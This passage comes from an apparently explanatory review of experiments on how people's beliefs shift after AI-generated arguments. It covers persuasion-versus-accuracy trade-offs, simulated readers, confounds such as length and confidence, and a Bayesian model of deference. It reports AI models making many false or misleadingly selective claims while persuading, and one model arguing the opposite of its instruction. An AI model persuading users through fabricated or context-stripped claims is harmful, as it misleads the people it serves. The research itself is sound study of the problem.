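The instruction changed what the AI could say rather than how people judged it, so the results don't show that people had become better at recognizing the truth. Arguments for the theories were more accurate in Study 3 than in Study 2 but less persuasive, which is the opposite of what should happen if people reward accuracy. Although the two studies had different participants, the obvious explanation is that the AI had lost its most impressive evidence because that evidence was made up.

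The AI could mislead people with accurate claims by mentioning suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 5.1 points in Study 3, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies.

The newer models in Study 4 were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Claude Opus 4.6 was more persuasive when it argued for the theories, Gemini 3 Pro when it argued against them, and Grok 4 was about equally persuasive either way. Claude raised belief the most and made the lowest share of false claims (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini), but three models are far too few to establish a pattern. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

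Arguments for the truth changed what people were willing to say publicly more than arguments for falsehoods did. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for one, it rose by about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may want better evidence for what they say in public than for what they only believe.

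The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. In Study 1, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. As with Jones and colleagues' feedback, people responded strongly once someone told them which information was wrong.

### Genuine mistakes

In all these experiments, the AI argued for false answers because the researchers had told it to. A chatbot in ordinary use is more likely to give a wrong answer by mistake, and its reasons may be less polished or contradict each other. *Confirmation bias* is more informative about such cases because its participants saw answers the model had reached by itself.

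In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after talking to a chatbot. The model's original answer was right for three of the four. People moved toward that answer by 1.51 log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong (p = 0.02). Someone who began with 50% confidence in the answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

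Good judgment does not fully explain this gap. In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people had noticed the chatbot contradicting itself, or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The questions the model got wrong also differed from those it got right, since the researchers could not randomly choose which ones it would get wrong.

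Seeing arguments for both answers made people move less toward the model's answer, but there is no good evidence that it made the slope steeper (interaction = 0.25 log-odds, p = 0.48).

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. They read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They moved 0.72 log-odds further toward GPT-4's right answers than toward its wrong ones. But their research also made them more confident in the wrong answers. This happened even in a group paid $15 for each correct answer, which is a reason to doubt that payment explains the quiz takers' resistance to wrong answers. People who had GPT-4's help got 73% to 74% of the questions right, about the same as a group of ten who did the research without it.

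Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. In an exploratory analysis, the list made the slope flatter by 0.22 log-odds (p = 0.028). People who had it were less convinced by right answers and just as likely to believe wrong ones. One reason may be that the lists were poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's questions would usefully guide a non-expert's research.

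## Correlations across large sets of conversations, and simulated readers

Most of the experiments so far compared a few kinds of argument that the researchers had chosen in advance. Researchers can also collect thousands of conversations, measure how the arguments differ, and see which differences go with more belief change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. (Kobi Hackenburg also led the later comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers.)

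The participants were adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI for about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies.

### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. This is a count rather than a rate, so a conversation can become denser just by becoming longer. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 AI messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% met this threshold.

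To check the method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages and rated their accuracy. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. This is reassuring, but all 198 messages came from one model, and the researchers picked them to range from no claims to ten and from completely false to completely true. Correlations are usually higher in a sample this varied than in an ordinary one, where most claims are true.

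Counts also depend on what qualifies as a claim. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to avoid facts, its conversations still contained an average of 7.1 claims, though hardly any were specific and empirical. The number of claims may be rising as models improve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model arguing about 60 of the same issues, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, but the comparison was not controlled.

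### What an extra claim is worth

The table shows how the eight strategies did in the last of the three experiments, which used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| What the researchers told the AI to do | Claims per conversation | Average agreement afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | 12.8 | 72.8 |
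| Be as persuasive as possible (no strategy) | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Listen first, then argue | 2.4 | 68.2 |

Combining all three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and agreement was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

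Persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. When the AI tried to show that other people agreed, it made about 12 claims, nearly as many as when it chose its own strategy, but participants' agreement was 2.8 points lower. It did no better than when it had no strategy and made about a third as many claims. Perhaps the popularity of a policy is a weaker reason to support it than evidence about its effects. If so, people were responding to the content of the claims as well as their number. But the strategies also differed in tone and structure, which could explain the gap instead.

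The researchers also estimated that the number of claims could account for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all conditions, and 75% among the models that came fully trained from their developers. A condition is one combination of model, training, strategy and personalization. Because these figures describe differences between conditions, the number of claims could still explain little of why one person changes her mind and another doesn't.

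One result fits this explanation less well. The researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the AI send that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The reward model seems to have selected mostly for something other than the number of claims, which might be better reasons, a friendlier tone, or something else.

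### More persuasive but less accurate

The prompts and training that made the AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The next table uses data from the last experiment to compare the facts-and-evidence strategy with the other seven combined. The number of accurate claims is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

| Model and strategy | Claims | Share accurate | Accurate claims | Persuasion (points) |
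|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other strategies | 2.9 | 90% | 3 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), facts | 10.9 | 84% | 9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5, other strategies | 8.3 | 82% | 7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5, facts | 22.3 | 72% | 16 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other strategies | 9.4 | 78% | 7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), facts | 27.8 | 62% | 17 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3, other strategies | 13.0 | 73% | 10 | 9.0 |
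| Grok-3, facts | 35.3 | 45% | 16 | 11.8 |

Asking for facts made all four models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were true. One plausible reason is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can reliably recall.

Changes in training had similar results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

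The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and did not detectably change how persuasive they were.

### The sign of the quality slope

Whether these results show a positive or a negative quality slope depends on how quality is measured. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the facts strategy moved people further. It also increased the number of claims and the number of accurate claims (from about 7 to about 17), so the slope is positive by either measure. But it lowered the share of claims that were accurate, so the slope is negative by that measure.

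The negative slope therefore doesn't mean that people find falsehoods more convincing. Even if false claims persuaded nobody and every true claim persuaded people equally, the facts strategy would still be more persuasive. A smaller share of its claims were true, but it produced more than twice as many true claims.

Grok-3 made the most claims, but with the facts strategy it persuaded people less than GPT-4.5, which made about the same number of accurate claims. Grok-3's false claims may have put people off. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

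Hackenburg and colleagues tested more directly whether false claims help persuasion by telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use made-up information. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). But the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could not have shown much either way. The researchers also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once they held the total number of claims constant. This suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the AI persuaded people. It doesn't show whether people would have been persuaded more if the same claims had been true.

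In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People seem to be bad at noticing false claims in a short political chat, so belief change would depend little on accuracy.

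### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

Like the experiments that removed evidence, the association between claims and persuasion doesn't show whether people respond to the evidence itself or only to the appearance of evidence in a reply full of figures and names.

The findings about accuracy don't settle this. Someone who thinks carefully about every claim but can't check any of them will still find a made-up statistic persuasive if it would be a good reason if true. Relevance is a better test, because people can judge for themselves whether a claim bears on the conclusion.

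Suppose an AI argues that buses should be free, and an experimenter adds ten claims to its case:

| Added claims | If people respond to evidence | If people respond to its appearance |
|---|---|---|
| True claims about cities that made buses free | More belief change | More belief change |
| Invented claims about such cities | More belief change, unless people can check | More belief change |
| True claims about how bus engines work | No extra belief change | More belief change |

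Only the last row separates the two explanations, provided that the experimenter assigns the versions at random and they differ in nothing else. Both explanations might also be partly right, in which case the engine facts would help a little and the facts about cities would help more. The difference between those two effects would be the quality slope for relevance.

Asking people whether they learned anything would not be enough, because people could feel informed by either kind of claim. Across the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments, how informed people felt correlated at 0.90 with their final agreement.

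### What the researchers randomized

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the model, its persuasion training, its strategy, and whether it received information about the participant. They also assigned some people to read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Differences between these groups are causal effects. For example, telling the AI to use facts raised persuasion by 2.29 points compared with giving it no strategy. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims or their accuracy.

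The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is therefore a causal effect only if the strategies influenced people solely through the number of claims. This is unlikely, because an AI that listens first asks more questions, and one that gives facts may write longer replies. The weak results from showing that other people agree, and the large gain from the reward model, also suggest that something besides the number of claims mattered.

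Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a developer can change a model's style and its knowledge at the same time. Comparisons between individual conversations have it too, and they are also affected by participants' influence on what the AI says. That influence also affected the analysis of strategies by Costello and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided it by comparing averages for randomly assigned strategies, but that left them with few data points and strategies that differed in several ways.

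### Simulated readers

An experiment that varied the number, relevance and accuracy of claims separately would need many versions of each argument and many participants. Using language models to simulate the readers might be cheaper. Two studies from 2026 tested how closely these simulated readers match real people.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK. Each person used a five-point scale to rate statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments about each topic, from a set of 27, rated the statements again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each model received the same comments and a description of the person that included their initial ratings, and had to produce that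 person's new ratings and rankings.

Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in their final ratings, but their average errors for individual people ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The simulated readers also changed their ratings more often than people did, though usually by smaller amounts. When the models also had to guess the initial ratings from people's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the final ratings systematically wrong.

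The models' rankings matter most for the quality slope, and they were almost unrelated to people's own, with average rank correlations between -0.04 and 0.02. A model can match the average belief change and still get the slope wrong, because the average doesn't reveal the slope in either simulations or human experiments. People also disagreed a lot with each other about which comments were convincing, so even a good simulation would have had trouble predicting individual rankings.

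The simulated readers also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Among readers simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, support for basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favor of it and by 0.05 when the statement was against it. Among people, support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on real exchanges from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The dataset had 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that the poster had not acknowledged. Each model played the poster and judged each reply. The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement.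 The models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of this disagreement may come from the human data, since a reply can influence a poster who never acknowledges it. But the models also responded to different features than people did. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post's were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones, although they made up just 1% of replies.

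Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted a reply that the poster hadn't in 37.6% of its judgments when it played the poster, but in 8.6% when it was asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Rewording the prompt could therefore also change the measured slope of belief change against argument quality.

A slope measured on simulated readers could be too steep or too shallow. Pohl and colleagues found that each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating, while real people disagreed more with each other. A difference in quality that affects nearly every simulated reader might therefore affect only some real ones. For replies that bring in new material, the slope could even have the wrong sign.

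However, neither study estimated a quality slope, and the average effect of a strong argument over a weak one should be easier to predict than each person's reaction. To test whether simulated readers can predict that average effect, researchers would need to randomly assign strong and weak versions of the same arguments to both people and models, then check whether the two slopes match across several topics and kinds of flaw. A match on irrelevant evidence, for example, would not guarantee a match on false evidence, which a model may recognize from its training when most people would not.

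## Length, detail, fluency and confidence as confounds

Strong and weak arguments usually differ in more than their strength. The strong ones may be longer, contain more figures, read more smoothly or sound more certain, and any of these could persuade people by itself. A feature that varies with argument quality and also affects belief is a *confound*. It can make the effect of quality on belief look larger or smaller than it is.

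### How a confound distorts the slope

Here is an invented example. Suppose that good reasoning adds 4 points of belief change, every extra 100 words adds 1 point, and a confident tone adds 3 points compared with a hesitant one. The true quality slope is 4, but the measured slope depends on how the experimenter writes the two versions:

| Strong version | Weak version | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
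| 200 words, confident | 200 words, confident | 4 |
| 400 words, confident | 200 words, confident | 6 |
| 200 words, confident | 400 words, confident | 2 |
| 200 words, confident | 200 words, hesitant | 7 |

Extra length makes the slope look too steep when the strong version is longer and too shallow when somebody has padded the weak one.

The last row resembles a debate between people who know how good their arguments are and hesitate when their case is weak. Readers then respond 7 points more to the strong argument, but 3 of those points come from the tone. If a language model writes both arguments confidently, readers lose that cue and the difference falls to 4 points. That figure measures how people respond to the reasoning itself, but it is too low as a measure of how well they tell good arguments from bad ones in ordinary life, where tone may help them.

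Models may sound confident whatever the quality of their arguments. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the confidence models stated in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. Those models are old, and newer ones may express doubt more often.

### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and confidence separately. They asked 179 people how likely it was that a model's answers to 40 questions were correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple choice on subjects such as physics and history, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

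Each answer came in one of nine forms, which combined a statement of the model's confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34.

People trusted the model's answer more when it was stated with more confidence and when its explanation was longer. The evidence for both effects was strong. Even for the smaller step from short to long explanations, the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. The model produced its answer before the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more likely to be right.

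Longer explanations didn't help people recognize right answers either. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is the bare-assertion arm. The explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were true. The data were about four times as likely if the explanations made no difference to this ability as if they did, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

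The researchers conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. But careful readers who couldn't check the claims would produce the same results, and the participants knew very little. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in only 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. They may have been responding to the number of reasons the longer explanations seemed to contain rather than to length itself.

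The confidence manipulation also changed the content of explanations, not only their tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 generated the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they have stuck together. The hesitant explanation was therefore a worse argument, so some of the apparent effect of tone could be an effect of argument quality.

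Length is also a confound when language models stand in for human readers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer arguments generally persuaded other language models more, especially on questions with objective answers.

### Giving readers the cue back

A model's wording often leaves out some of the information the model has about whether its answer is right. In another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations rated right answers above wrong ones about 59% of the time, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were higher for right answers 75% to 78% of the time. When the researchers kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, because they had no better answer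 to replace a doubtful one.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a more direct test, which added hedges to exactly those messages in which an AI partner was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones fell only from 79% to 74%. The gap between the two doubled from 20 percentage points to 40.

But hedging only the wrong messages required knowing in advance which ones were wrong. When the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty, about three in ten were attached to correct messages. People's acceptance of those messages fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences in this version were not statistically significant. People seem to have followed the hedges whether or not they were warranted. If the slope of belief change on argument quality gets steeper when the AI hedges its weak arguments, readers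 benefit, but they haven't necessarily become better at judging arguments.

### Detail

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both the confidence and the detail of an AI's responses. In the study, 304 Americans rated 24 statements from 0 to 100 before and after reading the AI's response to each. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions from ChangeMyView. Responses with little detail contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The AI's tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic, and emphatic responses used words such as "undoubtedly". Its default responses contained no hedges, so the researchers prompted it to add them.

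On average, people moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Neutral responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses had no significant effect on switching. Because persuasion didn't increase with every step in confidence, an experimenter whose weak arguments sounded less confident can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount per step.

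Detail added about 3.7 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The paper prints the same average, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which must be a mistake. If the researchers coded their regression in the usual way, this estimate applies to the hedged responses, but the effect of detail did not vary significantly with tone.

It is hard to say whether argument quality produced those 3.7 points. Sources and statistics are evidence, so a detailed response is a better argument if quality is measured by the amount of evidence. But it is also longer and looks better researched. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version with irrelevant figures, like the facts about bus engines, to separate these explanations. The AI also always gave the right answer on factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether detail would have made a wrong answer equally persuasive.

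People in this experiment misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases. They moved away from its actual position in 75% of those cases, compared with 13% of the others. Misreading was about equally common whatever the tone or level of detail. But if a weak argument is also confusing, some readers will mistake its conclusion for the opposite one, and argument quality will appear to affect belief change more than it does, even if nobody has weighed the reasons.

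### Persuasive style

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping their length and reading level similar. Its 320 participants each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student had passed a class or about whether somebody's income was above a certain level. For each decision, they saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. A quarter of participants saw no explanation. The others saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that GPT-4o had been asked to write in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

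Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but more persuasive styles did not raise the rate further. In an exploratory analysis, explanations made people follow the AI more often when it was wrong, and the increase was at least as large as when it was right. This agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that reasons raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

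The propaganda explanations were supposed to have the most persuasive style, but the request for fallacies should also have made them the worst arguments. In one, GPT-4o described an executive "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". People followed predictions slightly less often when the explanation was propaganda than when it was neutral. Even if that difference were reliable, it wouldn't show whether people had noticed bad reasoning or just disliked the bombast.

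The instruction may not have weakened the reasoning much, either. One explanation of why a student would pass included mostly the same facts as the neutral version but added that any other view was a "baseless attack" on the student's potential. Marusich and colleagues checked the texts for emotional and persuasive language but did not check whether the facts supported the prediction.

None of these experiments varied fluency alone. A direct test would present the same argument in smooth and clumsy prose, with the same facts and stated confidence. It should also include a weak argument in both kinds of prose, since good writing might hide a flaw, much as emotional wording made fallacies harder to name.

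### Tailoring, conversation and type of argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to keep the arguments the same and change how the AI delivered them. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on the role of teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

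- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's characteristics and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds

Attitudes generally shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The exception was the motivational interview about immigration, which had no significant effect. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

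This suggests that tailoring and conversation are unlikely to be large confounds in short political exchanges. But the researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of about 2 points, which is at least half the total effect. They could have missed a smaller advantage from tailoring or conversation, which could still distort estimates of a weak relationship between argument quality and belief change.

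To check that the arguments were the same across the four groups, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the AI's main argument to each person in one sentence. They converted the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and plotted them. The groups overlapped, which they took as evidence that argument quality did not differ. This is a weak test, because a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the support for a conclusion. The motivational interviews also overlapped with the other groups, even though the AI gave no arguments of its own in them, so the test would probably not have detected weak arguments either.

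*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, varied the type of argument. In messages of up to 100 words, GPT-3.5 tried to persuade Americans that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, using utilitarian arguments (about overall welfare), deontological arguments (about rights and duties), emotional appeals or stories. The sample of 632 people included a control group that only wrote about their own views.

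On a nine-point scale, support rose by an average of 0.55 points after utilitarian or deontological arguments and 0.58 after emotional appeals or stories. The data are consistent with a difference of up to about 0.3 points in either direction, or half the average effect. After seven weeks, only the stories had a statistically significant effect, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.77), so there is little evidence that the effect of stories lasts longer.

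An argument of any type can be strong or weak. A utilitarian argument can rest on a careful study or on a guess, and a story can illustrate a common problem or a freak event. Sheen asked participants whether the AI had talked about the good of society, used emotion or told a story, but not whether its reasons were good. In the sample conversations, arguments of all four types gave the same main reason, that legal sales would provide more kidneys and save lives. They may have been equally persuasive because they were versions of the same argument. Since Sheen did not compare strong and weak versions of any type, the results are consistent with argument quality having a large effect on belief change or no effect.

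### Designs that separate quality from style

The simplest remedy is to make one small edit to a text, such as replacing a relevant statistic with an irrelevant one. However, this tests only flaws that fit into a small edit, and readers may miss them, as the Nijmegen students missed the new tutorials. A slope near zero could then simply mean that the flaw was too subtle. The edited sentence may also clash with the rest of the text, making the weak version less coherent as well as less sound.

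When the arguments need more than a small change, experimenters can match them on length and readability, as Marusich and colleagues did. However, cutting a strong argument may remove the evidence that made it strong, and padding a weak one adds material that also affects readers. Obermaier and Koch's results suggest that extra weak arguments can make a message less persuasive, which would make the slope of belief change against argument quality too steep. Readability scores are also crude, because common formulas use only sentence length and syllables per word, so a clear text and a muddled one can get the same score.

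A *factorial design* combines every level of quality with every level of style. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is a good example. The researchers randomly assigned each AI explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not it contained a reasoning error. They changed the tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", and checked that this did not change the explanation's length.

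Averaging over the tones gives a quality slope that tone does not confound, and this needs few or no extra participants. Testing whether the slope depends on tone takes many more participants, because it requires estimating an interaction. Some combinations of quality and tone, such as a conclusive proof in hesitant language, may also seem odd, and people may react to the oddness.

Even a perfect design can give a misleading answer if it contains only one strong argument and one weak one, because each has its own peculiarities. The solution is to use several arguments at each level and treat them as *random effects*, meaning as a sample from all the arguments the experimenter could have used. Suppose there are *k* arguments at each level, each read by *n* different people. The standard error of the quality slope is then:

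√(2 × (s² / k + r² / (k × n)))

Here *s* is the standard deviation between the true effects of arguments at the same level, and *r* is the standard deviation between readers of the same argument. If *s* is 3 points and *r* is 20 points (invented but plausible numbers), the standard error with one argument and 1,000 readers per level is 4.3 points. Increasing the readers to 10,000 per level reduces it only to 4.25, but dividing the original 1,000 readers at each level among 20 arguments reduces it to 1.3.

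This is why Danry and colleagues' comparison of valid and invalid explanations was so uncertain. Wu and colleagues did better by using 240 statements and a regression that allowed each one its own starting level. Using more arguments takes more work, because researchers have to write and check 40, for example, instead of two. Language models make the writing easy, but somebody still has to check that the arguments meant to be strong are strong. Adding arguments also doesn't remove a confound that all the strong ones share. If all 20 strong arguments are longer than the weak ones, the slope will still include the effect of length.

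Finally, independent raters can score every version for quality, clarity and confidence without knowing which one is supposed to be strong. This would have shown whether the propaganda explanations or the hesitant physics explanation contained worse reasoning. But expert raters are expensive, and style can influence them too. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and others in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. Raters could instead read a bare outline of the premises and conclusion, which removes most of the style, but whoever writes the outline might accidentally fix flaws in the argument or introduce new ones.

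### Why adjusting for length can remove quality

Researchers who haven't matched the lengths in advance often try to correct for them afterward by adding length to the regression:

belief change = a + b × quality + c × words + error

The slope *b* now compares strong and weak arguments of the same length. This is reasonable if the extra words in the strong arguments are padding. But good reasons often need more words, because explaining how a study ruled out other causes takes longer than asserting that a policy works. In that case, adjusting for length also removes some of the effect of quality.

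Suppose, as an extreme case, that every good reason takes 50 words and moves people 2 points, and nothing else affects their beliefs. Strong arguments contain four good reasons on average and weak ones contain two, with some variation in each group. Strong arguments are therefore 100 words longer on average and move people 4 points more. A regression that includes length will fit the data perfectly with *c* = 0.04 points per word and *b* = 0. A researcher might conclude that people respond to length and ignore quality, when they respond only to good reasons.

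The data would look the same if people ignored the reasons and responded only to the number of words, so no regression on these data can separate the two explanations. The experimenter has to vary length and reasons separately, as Costello and colleagues partly did when they halved the AI's replies without making it less persuasive. If that isn't possible, it is better to report the slope both with and without adjusting for length. The true slope should lie between the two as long as the strong arguments are longer and extra words don't put people off.

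Adjusting for length is even riskier in live conversations. A person who finds the AI's argument interesting may ask more questions, which makes the conversation longer. Length then depends partly on the argument's quality and partly on how open the person was to persuasion, so adjusting for it could make the slope too steep or too shallow.

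## What a flat slope does and does not show

In several of the experiments, bad arguments changed people's beliefs about as much as good ones. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories roughly as much as it lowered it, and people who were unsure of an answer followed true and false advice about equally often. One explanation is *uncritical uptake*, where people accept a conclusion whether or not the adviser's reasons support it. But sensible readers, or an experiment that is too small or badly designed, can produce the same result.

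| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Uncritical uptake | Readers can find the flaw when asked and have grounds to doubt the adviser, but weak arguments still move them as far as strong ones |
| The difference in quality is too small to notice | Similar readers can't pick out the better version when they see both side by side |
| Readers can't judge the subject | Experts respond to the difference and other people don't, even when they look for a flaw |
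| Belief change is at its ceiling | Both versions take people close to the end of the scale, and a slope appears when people start further away |
| No argument works | Neither version moves people more than the control does |
| Too few participants | The confidence interval includes slopes large enough to matter |
| Reasonable deference | Belief change depends on how reliable readers think the adviser is |

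Several of these explanations can be true at once. In the final conversations of Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, for example, about 90% of people adopted the adviser's answer. That looks like a ceiling, because a better argument could hardly have won over many more. But their confidence ratings had room to move further. If a move from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other counts as 100 points, people could have moved about 61 points toward the adviser on average, and they moved about 45. They still moved about as far toward false answers as toward true ones, with an estimated difference of 0.1 points. A ceiling therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, although some individuals may have reached the end of the scale.

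### A Bayesian model of deference

Reasonable deference is the hardest explanation to tell apart from uncritical uptake. A simple model shows why:

posterior odds = prior odds × weight of the source × weight of the argument

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance is even odds and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. The prior odds are the reader's odds before she gets any advice, and the posterior odds are what her odds should be afterward. The weight of the source is how many times more likely the adviser is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. The weight of the argument is how many times more likely the adviser is to offer this particular argument if the claim is true than if it is false.

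Suppose a reader has no idea which of two answers to a physics question is right, so her odds are 1. She thinks the adviser gets such questions right 90% of the time, so the weight of the source is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The adviser gives her an argument about angular momentum, but she can't tell good arguments on that topic from bad ones. As far as she knows, she would be as likely to see an argument like this for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the argument's weight is 1. Her odds become 1 × 9 × 1 = 9, which makes her 90% confident, and she would be just as confident if the argument were terrible.

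Her quality slope is zero, but she has made no mistake. She relied on the adviser's record, which was all she knew. If she is right about that record, answers she accepts with 90% confidence will be correct 90% of the time. She could only have made her slope steeper by reacting to features of the argument that she didn't understand.

The next table adds a reader who can judge the arguments. A strong argument doubles her odds and a weak one halves them. All four readers start at 50%.

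| Adviser's supposed reliability | Can the reader judge the argument? | Confidence after a strong argument | Confidence after a weak argument | Quality slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 90% | Yes | 95% | 82% | 13 points |
| 60% | No | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 60% | Yes | 75% | 43% | 32 points |

The two readers who can judge the arguments do so equally well. For both, the odds after a strong argument are four times the odds after a weak one. But the slope in percentage points is less than half as steep for the reader who trusts her adviser, because she is already close to 100%. A researcher who compared only percentage points might think that trust had made her less critical. *Confirmation bias* used log-odds, which avoid this problem.

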